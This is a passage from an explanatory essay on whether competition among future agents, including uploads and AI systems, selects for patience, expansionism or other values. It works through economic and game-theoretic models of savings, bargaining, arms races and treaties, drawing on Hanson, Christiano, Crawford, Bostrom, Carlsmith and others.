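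He doubts this for three reasons. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. Future agents may also have less wasteful ways to prove themselves, as lenders today check bank statements rather than expensive watches. Finally, a signal can work by using up resources without being worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Future signals might be as beautiful as the nightingale's song, but they might also be ugly.

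The strongest argument seems to be that easier ways of proving something will replace harder ones. Suppose a dance takes a healthy person 10 units of effort and a sickly one 30, and a good partner is worth 20. Only the healthy will dance, so dancing proves health. But if a medical examination takes 1 unit and the sickly can't pass it, it proves the same thing with a tenth of the effort. People who dance only to prove their health will then stop.

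### Descendants for their own sake

Hanson predicts that our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will knowingly want more descendants. He argues that this also holds if whole communities or work teams reproduce as units.

Hanson warns that people often mistake making something more popular for evolutionary success. If someone makes the colour purple more popular, but the habits that led them to promote it are dying out, purple will probably decline too. He says the same of good works. If a group builds a bridge for everyone and raises fewer successors because of the expense, the bridge is useful, but fewer people will be inclined to build the next one.

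"More descendants" also needs a more exact definition. Hanson mentions that one detail to settle is how such agents would treat risks that all their descendants share. Suppose that in each generation every member of a lineage has an even chance of leaving three children or none. If their luck is independent, a large lineage grows by about half each generation. If they all have the same luck, the average growth is the same, but the chance that anyone is left after ten generations is 1 in 1,024. Selection should therefore favour agents that take many separate gambles and avoid shared ones.

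In a note added to the post, Hanson allows that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in some of them the agents who reproduce most also promote something else we value. He doubts that anyone could keep the world in such an equilibrium for long.

### Patience and altruism

Christiano reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), six years before his essay on strategy stealing. He argued that people with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources, so natural selection doesn't favour selfishness.

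He then had to explain why history looks so different. Animals can't plan for distant goals, so evolution gave them direct urges that lead them to multiply and gather resources. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values, so selection could act only on traits that children do inherit. Charitable foundations have a similar problem, because they grow by hiring people, who slowly pull the foundation's aims back towards those of the population it hires from.

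Christiano argues that selection will favour patience if future agents can plan far ahead and choose what their successors value. Patient investors end up richer. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care about government in 100 years will use their political influence to shape that government instead of winning victories today. The people with the most influence over the world in a thousand years would be those who care today about what happens then.

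Selection for patience leads to altruism only if patient people want good things. Christiano thought most of them do. Many of our selfish desires concern the near future and would lose influence, while people tend to be more generous when they think about the distant future. He guessed that, by his own standards, a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admitted that his impressions came mainly from academics and intellectuals. He also thought that altruists with only 1 percent of all resources would still create most of the value, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

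Christiano and Hanson agree more than their conclusions suggest. A patient altruist and an agent that wants only descendants would behave differently only once the altruist started spending. Suppose the altruist gives away 1 percent of its wealth every century but otherwise grows as fast as a rival that gives nothing. After 10,000 years it has about 37 percent as much as the rival. If competition ends before then, the altruist can spend what it has without being outcompeted. If competition never ends, Hanson's prediction looks stronger, unless good works bring back as much wealth as they use. They might if happy people were also the most productive workers.

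Hanson also expects competition to favour agents that plan far ahead. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he welcomes this because he thinks neglect of the distant future is among our worst problems. He calls it a "race to the top", since every nation, firm or family gains by learning to plan, even without an agreement. But *Long Views Are Competitive* adds that people with longer plans have less freedom in what they pursue. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art all day, go without food and betray every friend, while someone who cares about the next ten years needs food, a job and those friends.

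### Patient fanatics

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) reconstructed Christiano's argument from three premises and argued against each. The premises are that people who care about the long term will gain influence over those who don't, that their values are close to Christiano's, and that the future will be good if such people shape it. Crawford wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with preventing vast future suffering.

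Crawford's main objection is that fanatics can be patient too. Religious extremists and ethnic supremacists may care a great deal about the distant future. He models their spread with the *replicator equation*. If x_i is group i's share of the population, f_i is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate, then

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄).

A group's share of the population therefore grows whenever the group spreads faster than average. In Crawford's example, patient altruists start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while fanatics start at 0.2 percent and spread at a rate of 1.8. Everyone else is short-sighted and spreads at a rate of 1. The equation then gives these shares.

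| Time | Patient altruists | Patient fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

The altruists rise for the first eight steps because they grow faster than the short-sighted majority, but the fanatics grow faster than both. An observer who saw only those steps might conclude that Christiano was right.

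The rates are invented, and small changes to them matter a lot. Crawford says that altruists with an advantage of only a tenth over the short-sighted would go from 1 to 5 percent in 7 steps, but his equation gives between 16 and 17. He also grants that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than altruists forever. In another example, ten fanatical movements take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and fall back to 0.8 in between. One of them is always spreading faster than the altruists, who stay at 1.5, but each movement averages only 0.92, so the altruists win.

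The outcome therefore depends on averages over very long periods, which Crawford thinks nobody can estimate. Altruists may reason better and find it easier to compromise. Fanatics do well in times of fear, offer a strong sense of belonging and are more willing to seize power by force.

He also doubts that patient people will have the most influence. People who care about the far future may hesitate to do anything drastic because they know how badly it could turn out, while short-sighted people can change the future without meaning to. His example is Donald Trump withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. This shows that impatient people can have lasting effects, but not that impatience becomes more common over time. Selection might favour patience, but too slowly to prevent someone reckless from doing permanent damage first.

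Crawford adds that even if altruists took control, they might fail to build AI that shares their values, or later regret the values they gave it. A commenter on Christiano's post had suggested that agents with stable long-term goals might be too inefficient to survive among messier rivals. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to handle this, with a probability above 50 percent but not above 90.

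### The most patient household

Economists have proved a version of the claim that patience wins. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that differences in patience would divide society into two classes, one of which would own all the capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved this for a model with discrete time periods.

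Let β be the weight a household puts on next year relative to this one, and r the yearly return on capital after wear and tear. Roughly speaking, the household builds up capital if

β(1 + r) > 1

and runs it down if β(1 + r) is below 1. Suppose one household has a β of 0.98 and another 0.96. At a return of 6 percent, both save. But as they add machines and buildings, each new one adds less to output, so the return falls. Below about 4.2 percent, the less patient household starts to live off its capital. The other keeps saving until the return reaches about 2 percent. By then it owns everything, and the less patient household lives on its wages.

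Hayashi (2020) points out that this happens regardless of each household's earnings or starting capital. The spenders in the earlier example kept getting richer because the return on their wealth never fell. Here, patient households save so much that the return falls until everyone else decides to stop owning capital. In a continuous-time version, everyone else's capital reaches zero by some finite date.

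The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each household must live forever, or each generation must care about the next as much as about itself. A household's patience must never change, and nobody can steal. Households must also take the return on capital as given, which is an odd assumption for a household that ends up owning all the capital.

They also can't borrow against future wages. Economists call markets *complete* if people can trade claims on income at every date and in every possible situation. As *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* notes, a limit on borrowing makes markets incomplete. The limit protects the impatient. Without it, they could sell their future wages too, and would eventually work almost entirely for their creditors.

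The result can also fail if the population grows. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model an economy that new people keep entering without any wealth. In some cases the most patient still end up with all the capital, but in others less patient people keep some too. A likely reason is that the newcomers keep capital scarce, so the return on it stays high enough for less patient people to go on saving.

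### Accurate beliefs

Some people grow poor because they are wrong about the world. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that when markets are complete, only patience and beliefs affect who survives in the long run. People's attitudes to risk, for example, make no difference.

Suppose two farmers, Ann and Ben, put their savings into claims that pay out if the next year is wet or if it is dry. Each kind of year is equally likely, and Ann knows this, but Ben thinks the chance of a wet year is 60 percent. Each divides their savings according to what they believe, which is the best policy for people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they spend. Every year, the ratio of Ben's wealth to Ann's changes by a factor of

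(β_Ben/β_Ann) × (p_Ben/p_Ann),

where p is the probability each of them gave to the weather that occurred. If they are equally patient, a wet year multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and a dry one by 0.8. One year of each multiplies it by 0.96. After fifty wet years and fifty dry ones, Ben's wealth relative to Ann's is down to 13 percent of what it was.

But Ben's patience can make up for his mistake. If his β is 0.98 and hers is 0.95, the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by about 2% over one wet year and one dry year, so he slowly overtakes her. Many creeds combine a goal with claims about the world, so a patient sect with false beliefs could outgrow better-informed neighbours who save less.

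Blume and Easley also found that, other things being equal, markets favour people who learn from evidence by Bayes' rule, provided they didn't rule out the truth at the start. Among these learners, those who began by considering fewer possibilities do better.

When markets are incomplete, these conclusions may fail, and people's tastes can affect who survives. If Ann and Ben can own only land, Ben can't lose money by betting on rain. If he also expects terrible harvests and saves more out of fear, his mistake could make him richer than Ann.

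The theory has needed corrections. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to one of its theorems about when a trader's share of wealth must shrink to zero. Blume and Easley later showed that meeting the survival conditions in their own and others' earlier papers doesn't guarantee survival. The theory also assumes complete markets, which no real economy has, since nobody can sell the future wages of their unborn great-grandchildren.

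### Births and old endowments

Birth rates offer some evidence of selection in living populations. Bostrom reports that non-religious women have lower reproductive fitness than average. Suppose Catholics make up a quarter of a country's population, their 20 percent fertility advantage holds against everyone else, and all their children stay Catholic. They would become half the population in about six generations, or 180 years. But if one in eight of their children left the faith and nobody joined it, they would stay at a quarter.

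The figure for Catholics comes from a 2001 study by Kirk. It can't show by itself which of these will happen, because fitness here means the number of children people have, whatever those children believe. The groups compared may also differ in other ways, such as where they live, so religion may not explain the whole gap.

Bostrom also cites evidence that genes influence how many children people have. If they do, selection could strengthen the desire for children even in families whose children leave their parents' religion.

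None of this can safely be extrapolated to the far future. If 10,000 people sustained the Hutterites' rate of nine children per woman, and all their children survived, stayed in the community and had as many children themselves, there would be about 7.6 billion of them after nine generations. Long before then, they would run short of land, change their habits or see more of their children leave. Birth rates in an age of contraception are also a poor guide to agents that can copy themselves.

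Savings give a longer record, and so far patient savers haven't come to own most of the world's wealth. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson points out that financial returns have long been well above economic growth rates. Suppose a fund starts with a millionth of the world's wealth, earns 5 percent a year and reinvests everything. If the rest of the world's wealth grows at 3 percent, the fund will equal it after about 720 years. No European university or monastery owns half the world's wealth, though some are older than that.

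One of Hanson's three explanations is that genes may still control how much we care about the future. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so parents might value spending on the child half as much as spending on themselves. Over a 30-year generation, that is a discount of about 2.3 percent a year, which he considers close to real rates of return. A commenter objected that ageing explains the discount better, because people have little reason to save for their old age.

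People may also be too bad at long-term planning for anyone to trust them with large reserves. Hanson notes that 8 percent of world production goes into projects costing over a billion dollars each, and that these usually run late, go over budget and lose money on balance. He prefers the explanation that cultures learn slowly. They have found ways to invest in converts, children and war, which managers can't easily steal, but not yet a reliable way to hold wealth for centuries.

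If he is right, patience has failed mostly because nobody could make it last. Real families, unlike Becker's household, change their minds, and Hanson mentions the familiar pattern of fortunes that disappear within three generations. Agents that could bind their successors might therefore do much better than patient people have done so far.

### Can competition reward kindness?

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge questions whether fierce competition destroys everything except the urge to win. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for the rest, and each new species creates niches for others. When a species becomes common, its rivals also gain more by specialising against it, which biologists call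 *frequency-dependent selection*.

The savers took over their country because their advantage never shrank. If it had fallen as they became more common and disappeared when they owned 60 percent, the spenders would have kept 40 percent for good.

Millidge argues that many of our values came from competition. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight alone. Affection helps hold such a group together, anger makes people punish cheats, and curiosity leads them to find better ways of doing things. Other animals have similar drives, so he thinks a society of many AI systems might develop something like them.

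He lists conditions for this. Many agents must have roughly equal power and be able to gain from working together. They have to meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and communicate well. Cheating must be possible, because otherwise nobody needs values that guard against it. Agents must also have limited ability to calculate. A rule such as "don't steal" saves people from working out each time whether a theft would benefit them, so an agent that could always work this out wouldn't need the rule.

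AI systems could fail to meet several of these conditions. They might merge instead of trading, or read each other's minds so well that cheating became impossible. One might also become stronger than all the others combined, and so have no reason to fear a coalition, which could still threaten an agent that was only stronger than each of the others individually.

Commenters objected that useful cooperation isn't the same as friendship. One learned as a child to ask his parents for lifts and dropped the habit once it stopped being useful. An ally who is friendly only because it is useful might abandon you just as easily. Another commenter pointed out that machines could trust each other without including humans, or anyone conscious, in their society. A third mentioned how humans have treated other species, despite cooperating so well among themselves. A reply, apparently from Millidge, accepts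 that competition doesn't always produce goodness but maintains that it did in human evolution.

That history may be weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom imagines that life dies out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it begins, before anyone can think about the question. Any thinkers who appear will live on the remaining planets and look back on a long history of progress.

Even if luck played no part, we might not want the process to continue. Carlsmith illustrated this with fish in the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition* (2025). A middle-sized fish may be glad that evolution went beyond small fish, but it has no reason to want bigger ones that will eat it.

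### Would the winners' world be bad?

Carlsmith thinks that if competition did produce agents that value power and growth for their own sake, their world might be less bleak than people imagine. Locusts are stupid, a cancer kills the body it lives in, and neither can build spaceships. By contrast, agents that win a long contest against clever rivals would probably have to be extremely intelligent, so it matters what else comes with intelligence.

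Carlsmith leaves open whether all minds that can model themselves and reflect on their own states are conscious. If they all are, even a ruthless civilisation would contain a great deal of experience. Bostrom's empty society would then be possible only if the modules did their work without forming such minds. Consciousness alone wouldn't make a civilisation good, because the experience could be mostly suffering.

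He is less hopeful about the rest. Pleasure might come from getting what one wants, but he finds that harder to believe. Some people see beauty in anything that works well, such as a gazelle, but he doesn't see it in missiles. Cooperation may benefit equals without giving anyone a reason to be kind to the weak. He does think such a world might be varied and always changing, like an ecosystem, rather than endless copies of one machine.

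The opposing view is that optimising hard for one thing generally eliminates others. For example, a demanding employer may allow just enough holiday to keep people productive. If someone could build workers that never needed holidays, holidays would disappear, and joy or consciousness might too.

The difference between power and joy is not enough to establish this argument's conclusion. Suppose power and joy follow a joint normal distribution across designs for minds, with a correlation of 0.9, and we choose the most powerful of a million random designs. On average, it would be nearly five standard deviations above the mean in power and about 4.4 above it in joy, which is most of the gain in joy we would get by selecting for joy directly.

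Competition could eliminate joy if someone can build the same mind without it and save a little by doing so. Suppose joyful agents grow at 2.97 percent a year and joyless ones at 3 percent. Starting from equal shares, the joyless agents would hold 99 percent after about 16,000 years, long before a fleet could reach a distant galaxy. Whether joy survives therefore depends more on whether anyone can gain by removing it than on how often it accompanies power today.

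In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith said that selection could weaken even very intelligent agents' motivation to discover what is truly good and act on it, if weakening it brought any advantage. He was responding to the hope that such agents would do both. He compared this with mathematics, where competition usually favours correct results because they help science, and science brings power. But if errors in one branch of mathematics made people more powerful, strong enough selection might produce brilliant minds that were always wrong about that branch.

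He added that it matters how long selection lasts. If competition ended before it had worn away the winners' concern for what is good, they might still put their resources to good use. In his talk, Carlsmith compared a world run by expansionist values to nature today, which people also disagree about, and noted that such a world would still have wars. He thinks it might be acceptable, but he wouldn't simply let unlimited competition run, because he thinks it could plausibly turn out very badly.

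## Why might agreements among rivals fail to stop selection?

Rivals have often agreed to limit competition that they thought could turn out badly. Naval powers stopped racing to build battleships, and governments phased out chemicals that destroy ozone. But if the spenders proposed a law that froze each community's share of the country's wealth, the savers would vote against it, because they would gain nothing and give up centuries of growth in their share.

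The same reasoning covers many other agreements:

1. Rivals join an agreement freely only if each of them prefers it, by its own values, to what would happen otherwise.
2. When competition selects on values, at least one party gains a growing share of influence.
3. If that party wants the extra influence, and the competition costs it nothing that an agreement could save, it prefers the competition to continue.
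4. It will therefore refuse any agreement that does nothing except stop the selection, so no such agreement benefits everyone.

The third step doesn't always hold, because the party winning a race may also be wasting a lot of resources on it. Suppose two civilisations race to claim 100 galaxies, and each burns a fifth of what it wins. The hastier one claims 60 and keeps 48, and the other claims 40 and keeps 32. If they divide the galaxies equally and burn nothing, each gets 50. Both prefer this, so they sign an agreement to do it, and the hastier civilisation's share falls from 60 percent to 50.

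If the hastier civilisation could claim 70 galaxies, it would have 56 left after the race and would refuse an equal division. In general, a party that would win a share s and burn a fraction w of it will accept a treaty only if it gets at least

s(1 − w).

The winner of a wasteful race may agree to undo some of the selection in exchange for an end to the waste, but it won't give up more than it was losing to the waste. Savers waste nothing, so spenders can't offer them this kind of saving in return for a concession. Nor can rivals offer it to a party that enjoys burning resources, because that party doesn't see the burning as a loss.

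### An arms race against an expansionist

We can test the argument on the arms race between two powers with 100 units each, where arming uses 30 units and lets a power seize 40 from an unarmed rival. A still wants hospitals, but B is now an expansionist power that values growth for its own sake and counts only the units it spends on arms or takes from others. The table lists A's result first, then B's, each measured by that power's own values.

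| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 100 / 0 | 60 / 70 |
| **A arms** | 110 / 0 | 70 / 30 |

Both powers arm, as before, and A ends up with 70. A would still much prefer mutual restraint, which would give it 100. But B refuses, because mutual restraint would give it nothing, while the arms race gives it 30.

A might try to pay B to disarm. B would want more than 30, because that is how much it values its weapons. But A loses only 30 from the race and won't pay more than that, so no payment would make both of them better off.

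A can still pay B to leave it alone. Suppose B keeps its weapons, while A buys none and gives B x units in return for a promise not to attack. A then has 100 − x and B has 30 + x by its own count. Both do better than in the arms race if x is between 0 and 30. The gain comes from the 30 units that A no longer spends on defence, and the two powers bargain only over how to divide them.

Carlsmith says that one can't coordinate with agents of this kind, because they like what everybody else wants to stop. That is right about mutual restraint. But if B can keep a promise, both powers prefer some other outcome to the race, so every party loses even this arms race. The two powers can agree to end A's wasteful spending, but not B's expansion.

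The bargain may even help B expand. If they split the saving equally, A pays 15 and has 85 left. B has 70 left after buying its weapons and receives 15, so it also has 85. Each had 70 in the arms race, so each gains 15. But A will spend its gain on hospitals, while B will spend its gain on whatever lets it take more. A tribute above 15 would also leave B richer than A.

B's promise has to be binding, because once A has disarmed, B could take the tribute and then seize 40 more. A's threat to rearm gives B some reason not to attack. If the tribute is 15, B gains 40 at once by attacking but loses 15 in every later year, so it keeps its word only if it cares about each year at least 73 percent as much as the year before. Between two ordinary powers, 25 percent was enough. A larger tribute gives B more to lose, but even at 30, where A gains nothing from the deal, the figure must be at least 57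 percent. If A could not rearm after an attack, B would break its promise however much it cared about later years.

A doesn't have the same temptation, because it would have 70 instead of 85 if it stopped paying and bought weapons. The bargain therefore depends entirely on the expansionist keeping its word. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell treats such commitment problems as a general source of wasteful conflict.

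### Giving way a little at a time

The example assumes that both powers start each year with 100 units. If they keep what they gain, each year's tribute also affects later bargaining. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this with two states dividing territory. Every year, state 1 proposes a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or starts a war. War inflicts losses on both sides and eliminates the loser. A state's chance of winning increases with the amount of territory it held the year before.

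Let x₀ be state 1's present share of the territory, x the share it demands, and p(x) its chance of winning a war when it holds x. Let c be what a war costs state 2, measured in years of income from the whole territory, and δ the weight state 2 puts on next year. If state 2 values territory in proportion to its size, the largest demand it will accept satisfies

1 − p(x₀) − (1 − δ)c = (1 − δ)(1 − x) + δ[1 − p(x) − (1 − δ)c].

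The left side is the yearly average state 2 can expect if it fights now. The right side is what it can expect if it has one more year of peace with less land and then fights at worse odds. Fearon proves that, under his assumptions, state 1 always demands exactly this much and state 2 always gives way, so war never happens.

Suppose each extra percentage point of territory adds two points to a state's chance of winning a war, until victory is certain at 75 percent of the land. Let δ be 0.9 and let a war cost state 2 half a year's income from the whole territory. State 1 starts with 55 percent. In the first year it demands about half a point more. It has 62 percent after ten years and 73 percent after twenty. In the twenty-third year it demands everything, and state 2 agrees to disappear because it would certainly lose a war.

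At each step, both states prefer the agreement to a war. They never fight or destroy anything, but one of them still ends up with nothing.

The result changes if extra land matters less in war. Suppose that, between 10 and 90 percent of the territory, each extra point adds only half a point to the chance of winning. If state 1 starts with anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, its share moves towards 60 percent and settles there. It gets more than half because it makes all the demands. Fearon found that the broad pattern hardly depends on who makes the offers. When small gains greatly improve a state's military odds, a state with a large enough initial lead eliminates or nearly eliminates the weaker side. When small gains matter little, most starting points lead to a stable and roughly equal division.

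State 2 may choose a preventive war if giving up the next piece of land would make too much difference. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river or mountain range. A foothold on the far side may improve the attacker's odds so much that State 2 has no small, safe concession to offer.

Both states in Fearon's model just want territory, so the model describes a shift of power but not necessarily selection on values. It would also describe selection if one state had its 55 percent because of its values, for instance because it spent less on hospitals. Selection would then determine the terms of later bargains as well as the parties' present shares, so parties losing influence could get a better agreement today than next year.

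Fearon suggests that the same problem may arise without armies. A firm with a larger market share may do better in a price war, and so be able to demand an even larger share. When political parties negotiate an electoral system, they are also deciding how strong each will be in the next negotiation. A small party that accepts slightly unfavourable rules may have fewer seats to resist the next change.

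Assadi counts a future as chosen if it falls within the range of bargains that the dominant actors would have accepted at the start. A world that expansionists acquired through a long series of agreed concessions might therefore count as chosen. The definition is reasonable for distinguishing compromise from blind competition, but a future can meet it whether or not any of the weaker party's values survive.

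### What a treaty leaves out

An agreement can also stop one form of selection without stopping selection as a whole. When the Washington treaty limited battleships, navies competed in cruisers instead. Courts that protect property have a similar effect in the country of savers and spenders. Both communities gain from the courts, because otherwise they would have to pay for walls and guards. The savers still take over through thrift, even though this agreement works perfectly.

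The spenders could ask for a limit on inherited wealth, but then a community with more children might gain ground. If the law also limited family size, influence might go to whoever was best at winning converts. Each limit changes which values have the advantage. A limit can still be worth having if the remaining kinds of competition work more slowly or favour values that more people like. For example, the spenders might prefer competition through persuasion to competition through wealth.

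Selection can also act between groups, even when a group has stopped it within its own borders. Suppose a league of countries holds 90 percent of the world's wealth. Its members tax fast-growing fortunes and pay for music and feasts, so every community inside the league keeps a constant share of the league's wealth. As a result, the league's wealth grows at 2.5 percent a year, while outsiders' wealth grows at 3 percent. After about 450 years, the outsiders own half the world's wealth.

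Bostrom argues that if a power protects eudaemonic agents, those that stay conscious and keep up worthwhile activities, at the expense of its own productivity, rivals that care only about productivity will grow faster. In time, the power must give up its policy or become marginal. He allows an exception for policies that happen to make a power as productive as possible, because they don't put it at a competitive disadvantage. For example, a league whose concerts made its workers more inventive might keep up with its rivals indefinitely.

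Members may also abandon the league long before the 450 years have passed. Bostrom expects that powers that foresee being outcompeted may cut back on worthwhile activities in advance. A government that expects the league to collapse in two generations has less reason to support it now, and its neighbours may leave once they suspect that it will leave. If a population can copy itself within days, the collapse itself might come soon.

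An agreement may also fail because some competitors never signed it, including the signatories' own children. Bostrom also explains how new kinds of agent could appear in a population of uploads, even without copying errors. People might combine mental modules from different minds or give themselves new abilities, with unforeseen effects on their motives. Others might change as they grew up or encountered a new idea. A treaty could require the present parties to control such newcomers, but the newcomers themselves might not consent to it.

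Some newcomers could arrive from outside. Assadi mentions Lukas Finnveden's point that the problem recurs whenever civilisations from different planets meet. If one had restrained itself for a million years and the other hadn't, the first might be too weak to negotiate.

A treaty that keeps expansionists rare delays them less than one might hope. The savers needed 471 years to go from 1 percent of all wealth to half. Starting from one millionth, a group with the same advantage would need 1,416 years. Making the group ten thousand times smaller only about triples the time, because growth compounds. The treaty's parties have to keep finding and restraining such groups for as long as those groups can grow.

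### Forbidding expansionists before they exist

The argument so far has assumed that at least one of the negotiating parties benefits from selection, but there may be no such party yet. Suppose two ordinary powers could each build machines that fight better because they love conquest. Neither wants a universe full of such machines, but each fears that the other will build them. If all the present parties would prefer a ban, this is a collective-action problem, in which each side's best individual choice leads to a result that all want to avoid. Inspections, penalties and conditional contracts can help, as they can with other weapons.

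This exception is important because some of the most worrying values may be ones that hardly anyone holds today, in which case almost everyone would have the same reason to prevent them.

Timing matters much more when competition selects among values than in an ordinary arms race. Two states that have raced for fifty years can still agree to stop, because both still value other things, such as hospitals. But if they have spent those years building machines that value conquest for its own sake, and those machines now hold power, the machines must agree as well.

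The change needn't happen all at once. Suppose B starts out as an ordinary power and gradually comes to value expansion for its own sake. Let a be the weight it gives to this new aim, and 1 − a the weight it gives to the old one. Using the payoffs from the two versions of the arms race, mutual restraint is worth

100(1 − a)

to B, and mutual arming is worth

70(1 − a) + 30a.

B prefers restraint as long as a is below one half. But the treaty becomes harder to keep well before that point. If B cheats, it gains 10 + 60a at once and loses 30 − 60a in each later year. For the threat of a renewed arms race to deter it, the weight it puts on next year must be at least

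(10 + 60a)/40.

| Weight B gives to expansion | Yearly loss to B if restraint ends | Weight B must put on next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 24 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 15 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 6 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |

A government that cares about next year 80 percent as much as about this one would easily keep the treaty at first. It would break the treaty once expansion had more than 37 percent of the weight, but it would still honestly say that it preferred mutual restraint. If A looks only at B's stated wishes, it may not notice that the treaty has stopped working.

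A ban has to come early and catch gradual changes in values as well as sudden ones. Rivals can count each other's battleships much more easily than they can measure how far each has come to value building them for its own sake. A government may not notice this change in itself either, because a general who loves weapons and one who is merely cautious may ask for the same budget.

Bostrom assumes that people who would copy themselves without limit already exist. If they do, the ban also can't rely on unanimous support. He concludes that preventing new variants isn't enough, because the existing ones would have to disappear from the population, and he sees no way to bring that about that is both practical and ethical. A majority could still outlaw unlimited copying, but it would be overruling these people rather than reaching an agreement with them.

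Prevention seems most promising for values that nobody holds yet and that people would have to create deliberately. It does not help the spenders, because their rivals already exist.

### Trade between different values

Rivals can make a deal even if they want different outcomes. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay on whether the long-term future will be good, argues that they may do better when their goals differ. It describes a world in which most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while a minority want as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get almost everything it wants, even if the minority started with little power.

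The same could be true of a group that favours competition. If the savers wanted wealth only to build one enormous concert hall, the spenders could offer to build it now in return for a limit on the savers' share. The savers would lose influence but get their hall, so they would no longer want the extra influence, and the third step of the central argument would fail. How often such a deal works depends on how soon the favoured party has enough.

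Forethought lists several differences between groups that could make trade worthwhile. Some groups may care about living near our sun, while others don't mind where their resources are. Some may want things sooner or be more willing to take risks. Two groups may also be able to share the same resources, for instance if one wants people to be blissful and the other wants them to be wise. The essay adds that superintelligent AI might make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove one of the main obstacles to such deals today.

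But Forethought expects much less from trade between groups that care as much about the distant future as about the present and always want more resources. If one group wants as many galaxies as possible for cities and another wants as many as possible for temples, giving up a galaxy is a significant loss for either group. Expansionists are an extreme case, because they want everything that anyone else might want to keep. A may be able to secure peace by giving such a power resources, as in the tribute example, but one galaxy won't satisfy that power.

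Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. In one of Forethought's examples, two people care most about worship but pray to different gods, and a third cares mainly about the environment. Each believer probably has more to gain from a deal with the environmentalist than with the other believer, because no act of worship can serve both gods.

Trade can also speed up selection. Forethought mentions that people who don't discount the future might gain control of it much faster by trading than by waiting for their savings to grow. Suppose these people own 1 percent of a country's land, and the owners of the rest discount the future at 5 percent a year. If land prices stay constant, the right to own a field starting 100 years from now is worth only 0.76 percent of the field's current value to the owners who discount.

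The savers could therefore offer the spenders free use of the savers' land for a century, in return for ownership of the whole country afterwards. The spenders would value what they received at 0.99 percent of all the land and what they gave up at 0.75 percent, so both sides would gain by their own values. The savers would secure future ownership of the whole country as soon as the deal was made, whereas ordinary growth would have taken centuries to bring them even half of it.

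The spenders who sign might have no regrets, since they care little about what happens in a century, but their descendants would find that somebody else owned their homes. Whether the deal benefits everyone depends on whether those descendants count as parties to it. They may not accept a contract made before they were born.

Forethought also warns that people can use bargaining to extort others. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover pays. Even if she pays and no animal suffers, she may think the world would have been better without the person who made the threat. A may feel the same way about the expansionist power. The expansionist, however, would attack even if nobody ever paid tribute, because it enjoys taking things. Refusing to pay might discourage threats made for profit, but it wouldn't change what the expansionist wants.

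Trade seems more useful for protecting particular things than for stopping expansion. Forethought gives the example of a minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds. If most people are indifferent, and treating these minds well costs little, the minority can pay the majority to do it. An expansionist power might accept a similar offer. If keeping its workers happy costs it 1 percent of its wealth, and happy workers build ships just as well, it should agree to keep them happy for a payment of 2 percent.

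The price of compensating a faster-growing rival rises as selection goes on. Suppose A and B start with equal wealth, which grows at 2 percent a year for A and 3 percent for B. At first, 1 percent of A's wealth is enough to compensate B for treating B's workers well. After 471 years, B is 99 times as rich as A, and compensating B would take 99 percent of A's wealth, even ignoring what A has already paid. A does far better to buy a permanent guarantee at the start.

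Bostrom describes a similar opportunity during a war over resources. He sees no reason to expect all the eudaemonic agents to be on one side and all their rivals on the other. Many coalitions might compete for allies, and some eudaemonic agents could offer their support in return for lasting protection. If mind scanning and control over motives let allies prove that they would never change sides, the eudaemonic agents in the winning coalition could be permanently safe, even if they were less efficient than its other members. Without that commitment, their partners could renegotiate after victory, when they no longer needed the support.

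## What could protect values from selection, and at what cost?

People who want their values to survive may also look for protection that doesn't depend on a rival's word.

### Secure property and free choice

The least intrusive option is to protect everyone's property and let people spend it as they like. We see no need today to tax investment just to make people enjoy themselves more. If we want there to be eudaemonic agents, which have conscious and worthwhile lives, we can spend our own money on them or live that way ourselves. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

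If courts enforce property rights imperfectly, powerful rivals could seize eudaemonic agents' property in a coup, or take it more quietly by getting governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but because they are less productive, Bostrom expects more wealth to flow away from them than towards them. Even a small legal bias can greatly speed up a shift in wealth. Savers who start with 1 percent of all wealth take 471 years to reach half through thrift alone, but only about 54 if the law also moves 1 percent of the spenders' wealth to them every year.

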